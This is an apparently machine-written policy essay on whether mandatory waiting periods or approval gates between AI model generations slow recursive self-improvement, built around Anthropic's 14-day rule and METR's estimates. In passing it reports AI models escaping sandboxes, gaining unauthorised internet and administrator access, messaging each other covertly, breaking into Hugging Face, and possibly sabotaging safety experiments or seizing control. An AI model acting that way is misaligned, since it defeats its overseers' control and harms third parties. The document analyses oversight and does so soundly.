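# Mandatory approval gates between AI model generations as a way to slow succession

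## What an approval gate is and why it might help reviewers who understand little

An approval gate is a rule that a new artificial intelligence (AI) model may not move to a specified next step until a human approves it. The step might be sale to the public, use by the developer's own staff, or succession, in which the older model helps to build the next generation. Most arguments for such a rule depend on expert reviewers who can examine the model, find what is wrong with it and hold it back. Another argument is that the gate is worth having even though reviewers may understand little of the model, because it takes time. During the delay, accidents and outside research can come to light, and rival companies and governments can coordinate.

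The argument gained a real example on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, committed to a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier of AI capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using the model in capability research (research meant to make future models more capable). On the same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

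### How one model helps to build the next

A large model is produced by a training run, in which computers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers save copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints, and a checkpoint may already be good enough to do useful work. When the run ends, the company can give its own staff, including its AI researchers, use of the model before any customer sees it, which is called internal deployment. Public release comes later, if at all. Succession depends on internal deployment, so a rule that covers only public release does not slow succession.

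The older model's share of the work has grown quickly. Anthropic's staff wrote their code by hand until about 2023, then spent a couple of years pasting in snippets from chatbots. Now they direct agents, which are models that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark think that figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

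Building a model involves deciding which experiments to run as well as writing code, and Claude's record on those decisions is more mixed. On a standing test in which Claude rewrites a small training program to make it run faster, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Choosing a direction is harder. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen a wrong direction, and a judge (another copy of Claude) preferred the best model's suggested next step 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own index, up from under 1% in February. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical personal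 blog Tech Trenches, repeats the 26% figure without disputing it.

METR, an outside non-profit that measures what AI models can do, worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader estimate is "about double", with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR thought most useful, and that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating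 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said the amount is hard to pin down.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which people use AI models to build better models, which then do the same work faster. In its most extreme form, each Claude would build the next with no human involved, a prospect Clark described in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic has not reached that point, and researchers use the models mostly as assistants. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that METR judged AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

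New models now come weeks apart. The Indian Express reports that three Anthropic models, all unreleased when METR wrote, finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Tech Trenches dates the public release of Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September and that of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, 48 days later. Some of these may not count as new generations. A model generation is a model clearly more capable than the last one its developer trained, and people disagree about how large the improvement must be to count as clear.

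This pace limits what any reviewer can know. METR's researchers had eleven weeks, unpublished results and interviews with staff, and by their own account their understanding of what might slow progress changed several times. At least one new model finished training before they were done. A reviewer who insists on understanding a model first will often still be studying it after a more important successor has finished training.

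### What a gate is not

A waiting period sets a minimum time before the next step and ends automatically, whatever the reviewers think. An approval gate ends only when somebody says yes, so silence counts as refusal. The two are easy to confuse because most practical schemes benefit from both. Without a minimum wait, an approver can sign on the first afternoon, and the gate delays nothing. A waiting period alone ends on schedule even if something alarming happened the day before.

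A safety test with a pass mark differs from an approval gate, where the approver may refuse for any reason, including that nobody knows enough yet. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form of such a test: if a model has capability X, the developer must delay until mitigations Y are in place. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must first make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a legal version, based on American aircraft certification, that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. Independent testers would examine models for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, and a government agency could block a model that failed. Such a scheme depends on somebody knowing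 which capability is dangerous, how to draw it out of the model and which safeguard would address it, and it does not delay a model that passes immediately.

An open-ended pause stops development with no date for resuming. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, which is stronger still, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Favaro and Clark observed in June that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A well-drafted gate settles those points beforehand. Finishing a model triggers the restriction, approval lifts it, and the rule names who decides. Because a gate applies to each model separately and everyone expects most models to be approved, it is far easier to accept than a pause but also far weaker.

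### The argument in five premises

The case for a gate with poorly informed reviewers has five premises.

1. The gate delays succession: the next generation arrives later than it otherwise would.
2. Delay lets evidence surface, as incidents happen, outsiders publish research and staff notice what they missed when training ended.
3. A fixed decision point helps others to coordinate, because rivals and governments know when a decision will fall and can prepare for it.
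4. None of this requires the reviewers to understand the model.
5. The gate survives pressure. Approvers do not slide into signing at once, and developers do not route the work around them.

The benefits do not all depend on the same premises. The simplest benefit is extra time before the next model exists, which safety researchers, security teams and legislators can all use. It requires only the delay (premise 1) and a gate that lasts (premise 5). The size of this benefit depends on the effective delay, which is how much later the next generation arrives because of the gate. Researchers barred from using the new model for a month can still use the old one, design experiments and stockpile ideas. The computing power and results that accumulate form an overhang, which speeds progress once the wait ends, so a one-month wait may delay the next generation by much less than a month.

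A better-informed decision also requires evidence to surface during the wait (premise 2). This is unlikely unless somebody is using or studying the model at the time, since a model stored on a disconnected disk causes no incidents. Someone must then have the power to act on the evidence, which a gate provides and a fixed waiting period alone does not.

Coordination depends on the fixed decision point (premise 3) and the gate's durability (premise 5), and only a little on the length of the delay. A short delay might be enough if every rival knows the date. But if nobody outside the company can tell when the delay began, even ninety days might do nothing for coordination.

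Premise 4 yields no benefit of its own, but it means the other benefits don't depend on the reviewers' expertise. Without it, a gate is an ordinary review, which is only as useful as its reviewers are knowledgeable. It is also the easiest premise to overstate. It holds for time, which passes at the same rate whatever the reviewers know. It also holds for some evidence, since reviewers can grasp that a model broke into another company's servers without understanding its inner workings. But two tasks at the gate do take expertise: deciding whether a model is capable enough to fall under the rule, and deciding whether an experiment that could serve both capability and safety research counts as one or the other. If the reviewers cannot do these tasks, the developer will, and the developer has an interest in the answers. The premise should therefore be restated in a weaker form: reviewers need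 not understand the model to gain from delay, provided that somebody other than the developer can tell when the rule applies and what it forbids.

### From Beijing to "meaningful human approval"

Scientists called for human approval between AI generations before development reached its current pace. On 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things no AI system should do, the first of which is to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The same rule applies to creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", which covers succession. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify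 AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). They presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reported that the officials were enthusiastic.

The sentence sets a rule but names no approver, minimum time or grounds for refusal. Read literally, it permits what Anthropic does today, since people there still approve and assist every training run, and forbids only the most extreme form of recursive self-improvement. Elsewhere in the statement, the signatories set a very demanding pass mark: developers must demonstrate that they will not cross the lines, through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories were not thinking of reviewers who understand little. The Dialogues' fifth meeting, in London in 2026, concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and Tsinghua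 University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions loss of control only among the broader challenges to come.

A year after Beijing, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for "meaningful human approval" were still unclear. Their paper, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, does not supply those criteria, but it proposes safeguards that developers should have in place before AI reaches either of two thresholds.

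A company crosses the lower threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. The higher threshold is crossed when agents can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help. By then, developers should be disclosing new catastrophic risks quickly to their home governments and should have secured their software against theft, including by the AI itself. None of these safeguards is an approval gate, and the paper presents the thresholds as aids to communication that don't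 trigger any action.

Anthropic may already be near the lower threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of METR's acceleration, giving up AI would cut the pace from 1.9 to roughly 1.2 times the old rate, a loss of almost two fifths. This estimate is rough and relies on an uncertain figure, and METR's index tracks models' scores, not staff productivity. Nobody has measured how much losing half the researchers would slow progress.

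The paper gives reasons both for and against the five premises. It describes an "adaptation lag", in which safety work and government fall behind fast-changing capabilities, and this lag is a good reason to want delay and notice. Clymer and colleagues argue that society's ability to limit harm depends on how long governments have between learning of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. They add that, at the time of writing, the American and British AI institutes had no way to track models in internal use. A gate before internal research could provide both the time and the notice.

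But they also insist that developers should fully understand how they build their models, rather than merely know the facts, and should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. The worry is that a model with its own goals might commit sabotage by falsifying a safety experiment or planting flaws in the data that train its successor. Waiting does little against such sabotage, because a falsified result looks the same after 90 days unless somebody knows enough to check it. So premise 4 is weakest for the kind of model that the Beijing signatories feared.

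### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's fourteen days

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He treats self-improvement as a spectrum. Near one end, a model writes code for filtering data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other, a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. The waiting period, one of the speed limits, is his way of drawing a line between them. The terms below follow Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, which quotes the key passages at length. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the proposals are far too weak.

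| | Proposed law | Anthropic's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Each model that advances the frontier of capabilities |
| Length | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days after training |
| Forbidden use | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models | Research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models |
| Who may lengthen it | A qualified agency, substantially | Anthropic |
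| Standing | Outline of a law | Voluntary experiment |

*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and that Amodei says even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. The company has separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It has not adopted the 60 to 90 day wait on its own, and Häggström considers its refusal to act without guarantees from competitors a moral failure. Anthropic has a commercial reason not to act alone, since American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

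Strictly, both schemes are waiting periods. Anthropic's wording does not specify anyone whose approval is needed on the fifteenth day. The legal version is closer to a gate, because an agency could keep a model out of research for longer, but if the agency does nothing, the model starts work on its successor when the time is up. An overstretched or timid agency would therefore let through models that it would hold back under a true gate. The proposal also does not depend on reviewers being ignorant. Amodei would combine the wait with mandatory tests and a government power to block unsafe models, so anyone arguing for the delay has to show what it adds to those.

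Anthropic's rule deliberately covers only capability research. Work on alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend), security and safety may start at once. That exemption could help evidence to surface, since people will be studying the model during the 14-day wait. But it also makes the rule depend entirely on the boundary between capability and safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company draws that boundary itself. The same writer finds no provision in the essay for anyone to check the 14 days or to publish a log of which jobs used the new model. The wait begins when training ends, and the wording leaves open whether a checkpoint saved earlier could already be used for research.

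Anthropic's last three unreleased models finished training roughly one to two months apart. A 14-day wait would have ended before the next model was done, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would probably have been longer than at least one of the gaps.

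## How much a gate slows succession, and why its position matters

Anthropic's rule and Amodei's proposed law both keep a new model out of capability research for a time. A rule could instead delay the model's public release or the start of the training run for its successor. A gate of the same length slows succession by very different amounts at these three positions. A gate on public release does not slow the research loop, because the developer's own staff already have the model. A bar on using the new model for capability research slows the loop in part, because researchers go back to the previous model. A gate on the next training run slows the loop most, provided that the developer cannot use the wait to prepare.

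### Holding back public release

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a launch before it happened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the model would go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that the government would approve access customer by customer. The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, over concern that a capable model could be misused.

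For customers this was an approval gate in the strict sense, because they could not get access without approval. But it did not limit what OpenAI's own researchers could do with the model. The US government's voluntary 30-day review of models before release also leaves developers' internal use unrestricted, so it does not delay the next generation, though it may make the public wait 30 days longer.

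Developers can use a model internally long before they release it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that Anthropic put the first version of Claude Mythos into internal use on 24 February 2026. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the company had the model in house for at least six weeks before announcing it. The public still could not use it four months after internal use began. Three more Anthropic models finished training between July and October, so a four-month gap between internal use and release is long enough for the developer to train two or three others.

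The AI Futures post argues that delaying release alone can do harm. It describes a hypothetical sequence in which a company puts a model to work internally on AI research, uses it to help build a more capable one, and then releases the new model. The new model seizes control if it is able and inclined to. Otherwise, the company puts it to work internally and the sequence repeats. Although the catastrophe happens after a release, the mistake happens during the internal stage, when the new model gets its goals from the model that built it, months before anyone reviews it for release. In *AI 2027*, which is fiction written as a forecast, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. Company and government leaders are deferring to that successor by December. It kills people only in 2030, when a gate on release would be years too late.

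Delay at this position also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else can see. The author argues that a wide gap leaves society less able to understand the technology and respond to it, concentrates power in the company, and deprives outside safety researchers of better models to study. METR's data give some support to the first claim. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is hard to deny only when the unreleased models are included.

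The post also gives several reasons to delay public release, some of them serious. Public release gives criminals and terrorists access too. The post argues that delay helps against misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and probably does harm in the long run, since defenders learn less and then face bigger jumps in capability. Release also speeds up other companies, which can use the model for their own research or train their models on its outputs. The post calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" of release. A gate on release therefore slows succession at rival companies but not at the leader. Delaying release might also be a first step towards delaying internal use, in which case the post argues that supporters should admit that this is the plan.

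The author doubts that a company could simply never release a model that is able to take over. Such a model might appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people arguing against its release, or escape. Thieves might steal the weights, and competition would push towards release throughout. This is a prediction about models nobody has built, and the author is "far from confident" that rules which delay release do more harm than good. The narrower claim that a gate on release is in the wrong place to slow succession is much firmer.

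Several existing laws are open to much of the same criticism. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from 2027. The AI Futures author lists both among the laws that could widen the gap, but Maheshwari and colleagues explain that both laws, like the European Union's code of practice, also require developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues want a developer to write a risk report, including an argument that the model is safe, whenever it puts a substantially more capable model into internal use. A report doesn't delay anything by itself, but a gate at that point would need one.

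In a footnote, the AI Futures piece goes further. For models nearly or fully able to automate AI research, it argues that the best policy would be to release them to the public before using them for research inside the company, the reverse of the usual order. This would bar internal research use until release, and public use would help bring problems to light. It would also give every rival access to the model as soon as it was released.

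### Barring the new model from capability research

Suppose a developer has just finished a model and would normally put it to work on the next one straight away. Let *s*_old be the speed of research with the previous model's help, and *s*_new the speed with the new model's help, both measured against the same baseline. A rule keeps the new model out of capability research for *d* days. In that time the researchers, still using the previous model, get through *d* × *s*_old of work. With the new model, the same work would have taken *d* × *s*_old / *s*_new days. The rule costs them the difference:

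effective delay = *d* − *d* × *s*_old / *s*_new = *d*(1 − *s*_old / *s*_new)

If the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the baseline and the new one makes it twice as fast, a 14-day wait delays research by 14 × (1 − 0.75), or 3.5 days. If the speeds are 2 and 10 times the baseline, the same wait delays it by 14 × (1 − 0.2), or 11.2 days. The delay from a given wait depends only on the ratio of the two speeds. There is no delay if the new model is no better at research than the old one, and the delay is always less than 14 days, however good the new model is.

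The bar therefore places little burden on the developer while models improve gradually, and a heavy one when a model is a great leap over the last, which is when a runaway loop is most likely. A regulator doesn't need to know in advance which model will be the leap.

The formula applies only if the successor is still unfinished when the wait ends, so the delay has a ceiling. Suppose a successor would take 45 days with the new model's help. If research runs at a speed of 1.5 with the old model and 2 with the new one, the same work takes 60 days with the old model. A 60-day wait therefore delays the successor by 15 days, and so does a 90-day wait, because the successor is finished a month before the wait ends. For that successor, the upper half of Amodei's range adds no further delay. The extra month instead delays the generation after it.

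Research is also only part of each model's development cycle. A training run lasts as long as the chips take to do the computation, and a more capable AI assistant can shorten it only by finding a more efficient method. If the next run has already started when a new model finishes, barring that model from research may not delay the run at all. Such overlap is quite likely, since Anthropic's recent models finished one to two months apart.

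### What METR's estimate implies

METR's November estimate is the best available figure for these speeds because METR tried to measure the pace of capability progress itself, while most other figures measure how much code people write or how productive they feel. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old pace with AI's help and would be roughly 1.2 times without it.

If the newest model supplied the whole of that gain, losing it would slow research from 1.9 back to 1.2, and a 14-day wait would delay research by 5.3 days. This is close to the longest delay consistent with METR's central figure, because the gain actually built up over several models and the bar removes only the latest. If it built up over four models in equal proportions, each made research about 13% faster than the one before, and a 14-day wait would delay research by about a day and a half.

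The 5.3-day figure depends on uncertain inputs. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one, which would change the figure to 2.6 or 7.5 days. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

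Some evidence points to a larger effect. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which The Indian Express notes is double the gain they reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If both answers exaggerate by the same factor, the doubling still holds, and a 14-day wait would set work back by 7 days. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per day. He concluded that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree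 with him.

Other estimates are lower. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic published figures of at least 1.5 with Opus 5.5 and 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. A government that relied on the developer's public statements would probably have underestimated the acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgment that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall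 understates" the acceleration then under way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, and also considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The table applies the formula to each pair of speeds. It assumes a cycle long enough for the wait to take full effect.

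| Assumption | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's figure, gain spread over four models | 1.6 days | 7 days | 10 days |
| Speeds of 1.5 and 2 | 3.5 days | 15 days | 22.5 days |
| METR's figure, gain all from the newest model | 5.3 days | 23 days | 34 days |
| Staff polls, speeds of 6 and 12 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Speeds of 2 and 10 | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

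The evidence supports the upper rows for now, since nobody has measured one model taking research from twice its old speed to ten times. Such a jump may soon be possible, however. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. thezvi reproduces an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

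### Holding up the next training run

If all work on the next generation stops during a wait of *d* days, a cycle of *g* days becomes *g* + *d* days. The research speeds don't affect the added time, because a faster assistant can't speed up work that has stopped. A 45-day cycle becomes 59 days with a 14-day wait and 135 days with a 90-day wait.

Few rules would stop all work, though. A gate on the training run forbids only starting the run, so the developer can still design experiments, collect data and tune the method beforehand. If that preparation takes *p* days and the *d*-day wait begins when the last model is finished, the run starts *d* − *p* days late, or on time if *p* is larger than *d*. With a month of preparation, a 14-day gate causes no delay and a 90-day gate causes a delay of about 60 days. That can be less than the delay from barring the new model from research, so putting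 the gate at the last position is not enough.

The remedy is to begin the wait only when the developer declares that it is ready to train, so that the run starts the full *d* days late. The developer must commit to a plan before the wait begins, or it will declare itself ready early and prepare during the wait. It still gains some benefit, because it can accumulate ideas and computing power during the wait for use in later runs.

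Anthropic's postponement of its next model by at least six weeks is a delay at this position, because it moves the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of a training run) from November to January. The Straits Times reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if its safety and security work is unsatisfactory by January. Even if preparation during the delay recovers three of the six weeks, the postponement sets succession back further than a 14-day bar on the newest model could. The same report says that Anthropic has pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of others, so it has now tried delays at all three positions, each of which it chose and can end itself.

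OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. During research, the company confines the model to a sealed computing environment. Once the model is deployed internally, staff can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of the document by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The review before internal deployment is the one that matters for succession, because by the time of a review before external deployment, the model is already at work across the company.

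OpenAI also requires safeguards earlier for more dangerous models. Under *updating our preparedness framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal committee of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. This is a sensible way to position a gate, but it works only if somebody has the expertise to recognise the dangerous capability in time, and the case for uninformed reviewers depends on not needing that expertise.

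OpenAI's interruptions in the summer and autumn of 2026 came closest to stopping the loop. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts) while it strengthened its safeguards. On 20 September, a model in training found a fault in the network settings and got limited access to the internet. According to IT之家, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* dates the restart to 1 October, under a new rule that frontier training takes place offline.

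The older models couldn't continue the training during those 11 days either, so the runs in progress probably lost nearly all of that time. Under most of the assumptions in the table, a planned 14-day bar on the newest model delays its successor by less than this unplanned stop did.

While that stop was still in force, OpenAI proposed turning the practice into a standing requirement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that AI is not ready for that degree of rigour. Requiring documentation before a run continues matters because a gate only at the start would not cover what happens partway through, and the September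 model broke out during training.

A gate tied to training runs could also miss some improvements. OpenAI observes in its framework that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new run. A developer could improve a model several times this way without starting anything that the rule counts as a new run, and the gate would then apply to a shrinking part of the progress.

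### Ten generations on a shrinking cycle

So far, this section has treated each wait separately. Amodei is concerned about a loop in which each generation makes the next one arrive sooner, and in such a loop the waits add up differently. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this and is not a forecast.

Suppose the first generation takes 120 days and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before it, so the second takes 84 days, the third 59, and the fourth 41. The tenth takes less than five days, and all ten take about 389 days. If no work is allowed during a mandatory wait between each generation and the next, the nine waits add their full length to the total. Waits of 14 days bring it to about 515 days, and waits of 90 days bring it to about 1,199, more than three times the original.

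Each 14-day wait lengthens a cycle by a larger proportion as the cycles get shorter. The first wait turns an 84-day cycle into 98 days, an increase of a sixth, while the last turns a cycle of under five days into one of almost 19. The last four generations arrive within 36 days without waits and take about 92 days with them.

Barring only the newest model gives much smaller numbers. They are based on three assumptions: every generation requires the same amount of research, cycles shrink because each model speeds up research by the same proportion, and researchers always use the best model whose waiting period has ended.

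| Rule | No wait | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on public release only | 389 days | 389 days | 389 days |
| Bar on using the newest model | 389 days | 424 days | 560 days |
| No work on the next generation | 389 days | 515 days | 1,199 days |

With a 14-day wait, barring only the newest model delays the tenth generation by about 36 days, while stopping all work delays it by 126 days. With 90-day waits, the delays are about 171 and 810 days.

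The difference comes from a loophole in any rule that covers only the newest model. An older model whose wait has ended can keep building successors, with no limit on how many. In the 90-day case, the first-generation model finishes its wait and then builds the whole third generation while the second-generation model is still waiting. By the end, researchers are building the tenth generation with models from the fifth and sixth. The loop runs a few generations behind, but it still accelerates because the models that become available keep getting better.

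To close the loophole, a rule would have to limit how far an older model may advance the work. It could bar developers from finishing a new frontier model while the last one is still in its waiting period, or delay the training run as well. Anthropic's commitment and the passage where Amodei describes the legal version include neither condition, because both concern what the *new* model may do.

### Häggström's 84 days and the tightest loop

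Häggström objects that the 14-day rule would add little time before the catastrophe he expects. He supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude will bring Anthropic to the point where it can no longer stop its AI. He also supposes that no progress happens during the waits and that no overhang accumulates. Six 14-day waits then add 84 days, less than three months. He considers six generations optimistic and says the true number may be far smaller.

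Häggström's assumptions overstate the delay, because Anthropic's researchers will keep working with the previous model during each wait. Under the rule as written, each wait therefore adds less than 14 days of delay, and the six generations he assumes add less than 84. If researchers work at a speed of 1.5 with the previous model and 2 with the new one, six waits add 21 days. If each new model were five times as useful as the last, they would add 67. If the gain in METR's data comes from several models, they would add nine or ten.

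Amodei's defence is that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. This is a claim about the shape of the process, while Häggström's is about its total length. In the worked case without waits, the cycles shrink so fast that, on paper, an unlimited number of generations arrives within 400 days. No real company could do that, since training takes time and chips are finite, but this is the pattern people mean when they speak of a loop running out of control.

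Any fixed wait removes that pattern. If no model may do capability research until it is 14 days old, the speed of research each day depends on models that existed two weeks earlier, whose capabilities were limited. Progress can still be extremely fast, but it cannot run away within a single fortnight. Outside observers also get at least two weeks between the completion of an alarming model and its first use in building another. To that extent, Amodei is right that even a short wait breaks the tightest loop.

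Anthropic is not in that loop at present. Its models arrive a month or two apart, so a 14-day bar on the newest model has only a small effect. The wait would become a serious constraint once cycles fell to a few weeks, but by then the older models would be good enough to do much of the work. In the illustration with a 14-day bar, the seventh-generation model, barely two weeks old when it starts, builds the ninth generation alone in ten days, before the eighth generation's wait is over.

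Häggström therefore has the stronger argument about how much the present rule slows succession. He compares it with stopping altogether, which would delay succession far more but which Amodei considers infeasible and undesirable. But much of the rule's weakness comes from the length and position of the wait, and a legislator could change both. Six full waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days. Even a 14-day gate would keep every cycle above 14 days, however fast the models became, if it stopped all work on the next generation. In the worked case, the 14-day bar on the newest model lets the cycle fall to about eight days by the tenth generation.

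## What can come to light while the gate is closed

Barring a new model from capability research for 14 days may delay its successor by only a day or two, but anyone studying the model still gets the full 14 days. How much people discover about the model during a wait depends on how long the wait lasts and how much they use the model.

### Acting on an accident without understanding the model

Few people have the expertise to judge a model directly, because that requires predicting how it will behave in situations nobody has tried. A reviewer needs much less expertise to deal with an accident that has already happened. If a model has broken into another company's servers, she can check whether the report is true, find out whether anyone authorised the break-in, and ask the developer what caused it and what has changed since. If the answers don't satisfy her, she keeps the gate closed, much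 as American regulators were still withholding approval from thalidomide when its harms came to light in Europe.

Published findings can help in the same way. A reviewer who doesn't know how to defeat a model's safeguards can still read that several independent teams have done it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already lists outside research, experience with other deployed models and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. OpenAI's experts weigh these alongside their own tests, but a reviewer who understands little would have to rely on them almost entirely.

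Early warnings are harder to interpret than accidents, as the weeks before a July 2026 incident showed. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a similar message board, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal system. The next day, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of that system, and they took it offline and repaired it. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11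 July.

Specialists read those signs, and OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response. A less expert reviewer would hardly have read them better, but might have done better with a rule that keeps testing paused until someone fully explains a breach, because following the rule doesn't require guessing what the breach means. But a gate on capability research alone would probably not have applied, since a developer can reasonably call a hacking test security work.

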